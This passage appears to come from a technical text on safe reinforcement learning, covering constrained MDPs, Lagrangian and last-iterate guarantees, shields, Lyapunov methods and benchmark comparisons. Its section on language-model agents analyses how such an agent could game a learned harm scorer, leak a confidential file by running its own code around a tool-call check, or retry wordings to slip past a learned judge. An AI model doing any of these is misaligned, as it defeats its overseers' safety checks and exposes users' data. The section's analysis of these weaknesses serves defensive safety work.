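$$\sum_{k=1}^K\big[V^{\pi^*}(s_0)-V^{\pi_k}(s_0)\big],\qquad\sum_{k=1}^K\max\big(0,\,D^{\pi_k}(s_0)-d_0\big)$$

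The maximum keeps cautious episodes from cancelling dangerous ones. Zero violation in every episode is possible if the agent knows a safe baseline policy that leaves part of the budget unused. The agent mixes the baseline with the policy it wants to explore, and keeps the mixture safe even under the most pessimistic estimate. Suppose the baseline in the two rooms always takes the safe action. At first the risky action in B might fail every time, so the agent can take it on one visit in five, because ½ × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. This means it tries the action in about one episode in ten. After 1,000 episodes it has around 100 trials with 20 failures, and by the calculation for the robust shield it may now take the risk 69 per cent of the time.

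No policy in this sequence exceeds the budget, although 20 episodes end in failure. Because of this caution, the agent earns only 0.6 per episode during this first phase, while the best safe policy earns 3, so the agent's regret for the phase is 2,400. If the baseline already used the whole budget, the agent could not safely explore.

### The policy left at the end

Regret and violation bounds apply to the whole sequence of policies, but a robot's user normally deploys just one, usually the last. That policy can be unsafe even when the average over the sequence is good, as with the alternating Lagrangian policies in the two rooms.

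Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, prove a bound for the last policy itself. They add two terms, both with a small weight $\tau$. One rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, so that it changes gradually instead of switching from one action to another. The other pulls the multiplier towards zero at each update:

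$$\lambda\leftarrow(1-\eta\tau)\lambda+\eta\big(D^\pi(s_0)-d_0\big)$$

with limits that keep $\lambda$ within a fixed range. The oscillations now die out, but the policy ends up slightly over the budget. When $\lambda$ stops changing, the two parts of the update must cancel, so

$$D^\pi(s_0)-d_0=\tau\lambda$$

In the two rooms with a budget of 0.05, $\lambda$ settles near 30. With $\tau=0.0001$, the final policy takes the risk in B 53 per cent of the time and fails with probability 0.053, which exceeds the budget by 0.003. A designer who can't accept this excess can aim for a budget of 0.047. A smaller $\tau$ also reduces the excess but slows learning, because each update multiplies the distance to the solution by about $1-\eta\tau$, which is closer to 1 when $\tau$ is smaller.

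The guarantee holds only if some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. In a finite tabular problem, the number of episodes needed to reduce both the reward gap and the constraint violation to $\epsilon$ grows like $\epsilon^{-6}$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $\epsilon^{-14}$ in an earlier analysis of the same type of method. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes 64 times as many episodes, rather than 16,384 times as many. But the new bound also grows with the sixteenth power of the episode length, so it isn't a practical estimate of how much data a robot would need.

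Tran and colleagues extend the result to linear CMDPs and to more general function approximation, where the resources required depend on the complexity of the features rather than the number of states. They tested it on a small artificial problem with 15,000 policy updates, in which the regularised method oscillated much less than the ordinary one. The result gives stronger assurance about the final policy but doesn't limit violations during training, which must still take place where failures can be tolerated.

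### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent reads and writes text and calls tools such as an email program or a web browser. Its state is everything that has happened in the conversation and in the systems it can reach. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are more than $10^{4000}$ possible texts of 1,000 pieces, so no one can sample every action in every state, which the robust shield requires. The next state also depends on people and websites, whose behaviour has no fixed probabilities and may change in response to the agent.

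A developer can still train such an agent as a CMDP, with a second model that scores how harmful each answer is and a Lagrange multiplier that weighs harm against usefulness. The constraint limits the average score over the training conversations, so if dangerous requests are rare enough, the agent may handle all of them badly and stay within the limit. The score is also an estimate, and training rewards the agent for finding harmful answers that the scoring model rates as harmless. A last-iterate guarantee would help because the developer releases a single model, but it assumes that the score measures harm correctly.

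Rules on tool calls are closer to the classical shield. Suppose an agent must not send email after opening a confidential file unless the user has approved it. A two-state automaton can enforce this by checking each call before it runs. It needs no transition probabilities, because the forbidden call is itself the violation and the agent can always refrain from making it. This avoids the main difficulty in the example of the car in front of the wall, where the shield must identify which harmless-looking states make a later crash unavoidable.

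The guarantee covers only the events that the automaton can recognise. If the agent can also run its own programs, it could send the file's contents over the network without ever calling the email tool. A rule such as "do not reveal confidential information" is even harder to enforce, because someone or something must judge the meaning of each message. If a learned judge misses each violation independently with a probability of 1 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attempts will get through. An agent that can try different wordings may succeed more often, since its attempts need not be independent.

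## The guarantees, costs and measured results side by side

The table compares six methods under the assumptions that their guarantees require.

| Method | Constraint | When the guarantee holds | Required knowledge | Can it reach the best safe policy? | What grows with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | expected total cost | after the multiplier settles, and sometimes only on average over policies | none, but some safe policy must exist | in theory, though the last policy may alternate between too risky and too cautious | rounds of learning at changing prices |
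| Lyapunov-based safe policy iteration | expected total cost | for every policy the exact algorithm produces | dynamics and a safe baseline | not guaranteed | one small linear program per state and round |
| Feasible policy iteration | hard constraint, one certain outcome per action | inside the feasible region, which never shrinks | dynamics | yes, in a finite model | number of states and rounds |
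| Stability-based Lyapunov learning | return to an equilibrium without leaving a region | inside the certified region, with high probability if the model is learned | a safe first controller and bounds on the dynamics | only if that policy passes the stability test | grid points, exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Classical shield | hard constraint | from the first action | all possible outcomes, without probabilities | yes, among policies that satisfy the hard constraint | states in the game, exponentially with the number of state variables |
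| State-augmented shield | probability of failure | from the first action | transition probabilities relevant to safety | yes, if the bound on unavoidable risk is exact | states in the safety model, and safety levels to declare |

Four of the methods apply to the two-room example with its budget of 0.1:

| | Lagrangian training | Safe policy iteration | Classical shield | State-augmented shield |
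|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final expected reward | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 3 |

Lagrangian training reaches 3, but only after producing several policies that fail at twice the permitted rate. Safe policy iteration earns 2.5 if it spreads the unused budget evenly, and between 2 and 3 if its linear program breaks the tie differently. Feasible policy iteration does not apply because the agent enters a room at random. Stability methods don't apply either, because the agent has no equilibrium to return to.

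### Differences that decide the choice

Safe policy iteration guarantees safety only for its own updates, whereas a shield enforces safety whatever algorithm trains the policy. Suppose a developer takes the policy that earns 2.5 in the two rooms and trains it further with an ordinary algorithm. The new policy will take both risks and fail with probability 0.2, because nothing enforces the Lyapunov limits any more. A state-augmented shield would limit the same learner's failure probability to 0.1.

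A shield protects the agent only while the shield is in place. In the experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield at the end of training, and the shield's corrections prevented the violations.

The type of constraint matters at least as much as the method. A budget on expected cost permits rare, severe failures. Suppose a delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for scraping a wall and 1,000 for hitting a person, and the budget is 1 per trip. A robot that never scrapes a wall but hits a person once in a thousand trips stays within this budget, yet a fleet of them making 10,000 trips a day would hit ten people a day.

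A hard constraint on hitting people would forbid this, but it requires a policy that is certain to avoid them. If someone can step out from behind a shelf at any moment, perhaps only a robot that never moves can meet that requirement. The designer then has to choose an acceptable probability of hitting someone, separate from the budget for scrapes. If that probability is one in a million per trip, the same fleet would hit someone about once every 100 days.

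An engineer can also check a shield without examining the learner. In the *Pac-Man* task of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. The shield's model leaves out the coins because they do not affect whether the ghost catches the agent. This model has just over 100,000 states. Including a hundred coins, each either present or collected, would multiply that number by $2^{100}$.

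The engineer can also check the shield's table without trusting the program that computed it. The table is a valid upper bound on unavoidable risk if its values lie between 0 and 1, every failure state has the value 1, and in every other state some action leads to an average next value no higher than the state's own. With 100,000 states and five actions, this takes half a million averages, which is trivial for a computer. The check needs repeating only if the model or the table changes. It can't detect errors in the model.

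### Where the computing time goes

Yang and colleagues argue that Lagrangian methods should in theory converge about an order of magnitude more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning, because every change in the multiplier creates a new learning problem. Practical versions update the policy and the multiplier together, which saves time, but each changes before the other has settled.

Feasible policy iteration only adds one calculation per round. With the constraint decay function, the feasibility values of a policy are

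$$F^\pi=(I-\gamma C P^\pi)^{-1}c$$

Here $c$ marks the states that violate the constraint, $P^\pi$ contains the transitions under the policy, and $C$ removes the transitions out of violating states. The formula has the same form as the one for the policy's value, $V^\pi=(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}r^\pi$, so identifying the feasible region takes about as much computation as evaluating the policy. In a deterministic model each state has one successor, so the computer can work backwards from the violations in time proportional to the number of states, without inverting a matrix.

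A shield with a precomputed table does most of its calculation once, before training, while safe policy iteration solves its linear programs again in every round. The state-augmented shield leaves part of the calculation to the learner, which must also choose safety levels.

### Combining the methods

The state-augmented shield itself combines dynamic programming with ordinary reinforcement learning. Value iteration computes the table that the shield uses, and a learning algorithm such as PPO finds the policy. The two parts don't automatically work together, because the permitted action probabilities form a region that changes shape with the safety level, while a neural network has a fixed set of outputs.

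Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by having the network pick a first and a second choice of action. If the first choice fits within the safety level, the agent takes it. If only the second fits, the agent mixes the two, taking the first as often as the level allows. In room B at a level of 0.1, with the risky action first and the safe one second, the agent takes the risky action half the time. If neither choice fits, the agent uses a weighted average of permitted mixtures. Four actions give 16 ordered pairs, which are enough to produce every corner of the permitted region. Some optimal policy uses only these corners, so restricting the network to pairs does not reduce the maximum reward.

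*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* combines a Lagrangian penalty, a Lyapunov function and a shield. In this 2026 method, training penalises actions for which a learned Lyapunov function does not fall fast enough. At run time, a projection corrects any action that still violates the condition. The projection is cheap because the function's rate of change depends linearly on the motor torque $\tau$, apart from a constant:

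$$\dot V=p(x)+q(x)^\top\tau$$

Suppose $p=0.3$ and $q=-0.5$ in the current state, and $V$ must fall by at least 0.2 per second. The torque must be at least $(0.3+0.2)/0.5=1$. If the network outputs 0.6, the shield raises it to 1. If the motor can deliver at most 0.8, no permitted torque meets the condition, so the designer needs another fallback. The correction guarantees stability only if the learned function is a Lyapunov function in the region where the robot operates.

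The penalty only reduces the need for corrections, so the projection is still necessary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns against treating a Lagrangian method as a hard safety filter and notes that physical systems often need safeguards during both training and deployment.

A designer can also use different methods for different harms. A classical shield could keep a warehouse robot from hitting people, while a Lagrange multiplier limits how often it drives over wet floor. This works only if some policy that the shield allows also meets the budget. If the only route that avoids people crosses two wet tiles per trip, no multiplier can bring the average down to a budget of 0.5.

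Applying two shields in sequence is riskier than using one shield for both rules. Suppose the first shield keeps a car away from the kerb and the second keeps it away from cyclists. After the first shield has finished its check, the second may replace a dangerous action with one that steers into the kerb. The designer should compute one shield for both rules, or at least restrict every replacement to actions that both shields allow.

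### The state-augmented shield against constrained policy-gradient methods

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared PPO using their shield against ordinary PPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO. The main results are averages over ten training runs.

| Task | States | Longest episode | Training steps | Permitted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 25,000 | 0.001 |
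| Small grid with bombs | 81 | 100 | 25,000 | 0.05 |
| Large grid with bombs | 900 | 250 | 100,000 | 0.05 |
| Bridge over lava, two versions | 400 | 600 | 200,000 | 0.01 |
| *Pac-Man* | over 100,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.01 |

In the streaming task, the agent loses 1 point for every step with an empty data buffer and may use the fast connection at most 20 times in 40 steps. In the grid tasks, it earns 1 point for reaching a goal, and its moves sometimes go in a random direction.

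The shielded agent stayed within the permitted failure probability on every task, during training and testing. Its reward reached or nearly reached 1 on the bomb grids and both bridges. It learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO on most tasks and much more slowly on the bridges, where ordinary PPO immediately learned the direct but dangerous route. CPO and Lagrangian PPO appeared to learn the constraints, but the shielded agent clearly outperformed both.

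Because the two constrained methods performed poorly under such strict limits, the researchers repeated the comparison with a permitted failure probability of 0.5 and three runs. CPO then approached the best policy on the streaming task and the small bomb grid, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. Lagrangian PPO did not converge on either. On the larger bomb grid, the bridges and a second streaming task, neither method converged within a million steps.

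The comparison favored the shield, which received the transition probabilities relevant to safety, while CPO and Lagrangian PPO had to discover the dangers by trial and error. The experiment therefore shows how valuable a correct safety model can be, but not that a shield would beat CPO if both had to learn one.

The settings may also have held back Lagrangian PPO. Its multiplier started at 10, and each round of learning used 2,048 steps, so 25,000 steps allowed only 12 rounds. If the multiplier changes once per round with a step size of 1 and a limit of 0.01, 12 rounds without a failure would lower it only to 9.88. On the grids, trying for a goal worth 1 is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below one in eleven. An untrained agent fails more often than that near lava or bombs, so it may learn to stay away before it can learn a safe route. Longer training did not help much with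 this because the rounds were also longer, and a million steps at 20,000 per round allowed only 50 rounds. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest slow convergence of the multiplier as the likely cause.

The limits listed for the streaming task also differ, at 0.001 for the shield and 0.01 for the constrained baselines, which gave the baselines slightly more freedom.

### The joint operator on simulated robots

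Rao and colleagues' joint Bellman operator learns reward and safety together without a model. They tested it on 11 simulated tasks, three from Gymnasium and eight from Safety Gymnasium, two standard collections of reinforcement learning environments. In the Gymnasium tasks, a robot must not fall over. In the Safety Gymnasium tasks, it earns reward for moving forward but must obey a speed limit. An adversary trained alongside the robot pushes its body to make it fall or break the limit.

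The baselines were a safety filter and three CMDP methods. The filter follows a policy trained only for reward until the policy's next action looks unsafe, then takes the safest action according to a separately learned safety value. Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) first updates the policy to raise reward, then moves it back towards meeting the constraint. The other two CMDP methods are PPO and SAC, each with a Lagrange multiplier. Each method had five training runs, each followed by 300 test episodes. The table gives average reward, with average violations per episode in brackets.

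| Task | Joint operator | Safety filter | PCPO | Lagrangian PPO | Lagrangian SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, balance | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0) | 1,374 (0) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Pendulum, balance | 999 (0) | 1,000 (0) | 35 (1.00) | 506 (0.60) | 1,000 (0) |
| Walker, balance | 2,870 (0) | 973 (0) | 850 (0.01) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Ant, speed limit, version 0 | 941 (0) | 674 (0.05) | −1,510 (0.04) | 113 (0.89) | 1,252 (0.12) |
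| Ant, speed limit, version 1 | 941 (0) | 633 (0) | −2,916 (0.38) | 63 (1.03) | 582 (0.97) |
| Cheetah, speed limit, version 0 | 1,783 (0) | 986 (0.01) | 453 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| Cheetah, speed limit, version 1 | 2,238 (0) | 1,152 (0) | 422 (0) | 2,296 (0.36) | 1,687 (0.47) |
| Hopper, speed limit, version 0 | 1,056 (0) | 974 (0) | 937 (0.90) | 1,016 (1.38) | 1,046 (17.06) |
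| Hopper, speed limit, version 1 | 1,329 (0.02) | 1,001 (0) | 1,039 (0.01) | 1,274 (4.11) | 1,027 (0) |
| Walker, speed limit, version 0 | 1,842 (0.01) | 547 (0.35) | 640 (0.22) | 1,583 (1.56) | 462 (0.76) |
| Walker, speed limit, version 1 | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 829 (0.11) | 1,178 (1.52) | 433 (0.60) |

The joint operator had the highest reward on six tasks and at most 0.03 violations per episode on any task. The joint operator and the safety filter each averaged zero violations on seven tasks, five of which were the same, but the filter had lower reward on every task except the pendulum. The joint operator's main advantage over the filter was therefore higher reward, although it was also safer on the walker's speed-limit tasks.

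Some averages hide large differences between training runs. Lagrangian PPO had 152.87 violations per episode on the first cheetah task, with a standard deviation of 341 across runs. Almost exactly these figures would result if one of the five runs averaged about 760 violations and the other four had almost none. A user could therefore train with this method several times without problems and then get a very unsafe policy.

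The joint operator has no safety guarantee during training, but its training violations stayed near zero on the speed-limit tasks and on two of the three balance tasks.

This comparison was more even than the one for the state-augmented shield, because no method received the dynamics and every method faced an adversary. But the researchers tuned the joint operator's safety scale $K$ separately for each type of robot, to values from 200 to 1,200, which gives the joint operator an advantage unless they tuned the baselines with similar care.

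The cost limit of 0 also put the Lagrangian methods at a disadvantage. They adjust the multiplier by the difference between the measured cost and the limit. Because the cost is never negative, the multiplier can rise after an accident but never fall. The proof of zero duality gap also requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and no such policy exists when the limit is 0.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) gives an idea of how strongly this can affect reward. Its agents choose among options, which are short routines of several actions. With a cost limit of 0 on the larger of two maps, the Lagrangian agent's return fell as the multiplier's step size rose:

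| Multiplier step size | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return over three runs | 817 | 638 | 370 | 206 |

A comparison that tried only the largest step size would have credited the Lagrangian method with a quarter of the return it could achieve.

### An exact test on a small system

Rao and colleagues also compared the joint operator with several ways of adding a shield to a finished policy, this time without neural networks. A point moves along a line and must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, but its reward is highest at 1.2. The model has 60,379 states and nine possible accelerations. All methods used exact calculations with the same model, so the comparison was even. The table shows each policy's average and largest loss of value across states, compared with the best safe policy.

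| Method | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action with the highest unconstrained value | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Safe action closest to the unconstrained choice | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Unconstrained choice if safe, otherwise the safest action | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Joint operator, $K$ = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint operator, $K$ = 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint operator, $K$ = 5,000 | 1.11 | 3.56 |
| Joint operator, $K$ = 1,000 | 5.61 | 11.20 |

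No method violated the constraint. The shields lost some reward because they relied on a policy that had learned to move the point toward 1.2. That policy's values were calculated as if the point could later leave the permitted range, which the shields prevent.

The researchers found the best safe policy by running value iteration with only the safe actions. A learner that trains behind a classical shield solves the same problem and, if it converges, reaches the same optimum. The joint operator's advantage in this test is therefore over shields added after training. With $K$ at 10,000 or below, the joint operator did worse than all three.

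The robot experiments probably used a smaller $K$ than the optimality proof requires. On the hopper's balance task, the average return was 3,267 over at most 1,000 steps, so some steps earned at least 3.27. With rewards that large, $\gamma=0.99$ and $K=800$, the proof would require every safe policy to keep a worst margin of at least 0.41, in the units of the original safety margin. The robot results are good, but they are evidence about a tuned approximation, not the method in the proof.

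### Older and newer comparisons

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski et al., 2022) addresses the narrower question of how to correct actions when the safe ones are known. It compares masking, which removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, with projection onto the closest safe action and replacement by another safe action. In one set of results, the average return was −0.07 with masking and −0.08 with either projection or a randomly sampled replacement. Penalising the agent for corrections lowered the average to −0.10 for both projection and replacement. The variation within each method was about as large as these averages, so the figures don't support a ranking. All three methods need the same kind of safety information, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a shield with a learner that has no model.

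Several later experiments gave the shield information that the methods it was compared with lacked. The planning shield of Banerjee and colleagues earned 29 per cent more reward than the original model-predictive shield, and that comparison was even because both had an exact simulator and a safe backup policy. CPO and Lagrangian PPO had neither. They also lacked the Gaussian-process shield's trusted backup controller, and they often earned more reward than that shield but continued to commit safety violations.

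Pranger and Könighofer used PPO both with and without a shield, so the difference in their results comes from the shield and its correct model of the grid, not from the learning algorithm.

*ProSh* (2025) tests a newer probabilistic shield against five constrained learning algorithms on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs each. The baselines include CPO, two Lagrangian methods and PPO-Sauté, which records past cost in the state, an idea from Sootla and colleagues. In most cases PPO-Sauté was the only baseline that stayed safe during training, while others earned more reward by taking more risk. The researchers acknowledge that such methods are not always directly comparable. Ranking them by reward alone would favour the riskier methods.

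*ProSh* runs its baselines with the default settings of a software library. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* instead tries six penalties for the agent with a modified reward, and several cost limits and step sizes for the Lagrangian agent. From the Lagrangian settings that solved the task, it selects those with the fewest violations. Tuning the baselines this way is a better test of what they can do, although a user who can tolerate a few violations might prefer a setting with more reward.

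None of these comparisons includes the original safe policy iteration of Chow and colleagues. The grids with bombs and lava would suit a test of it against the state-augmented shield, because both methods could use the known dynamics and the same failure budget. On the two rooms, the shield's optimum is 0.5 higher, but its learner still has to find the right safety levels. Safe policy iteration doesn't need that search, so on a larger problem it might reach a good policy sooner, even if the shield eventually permits a better one.
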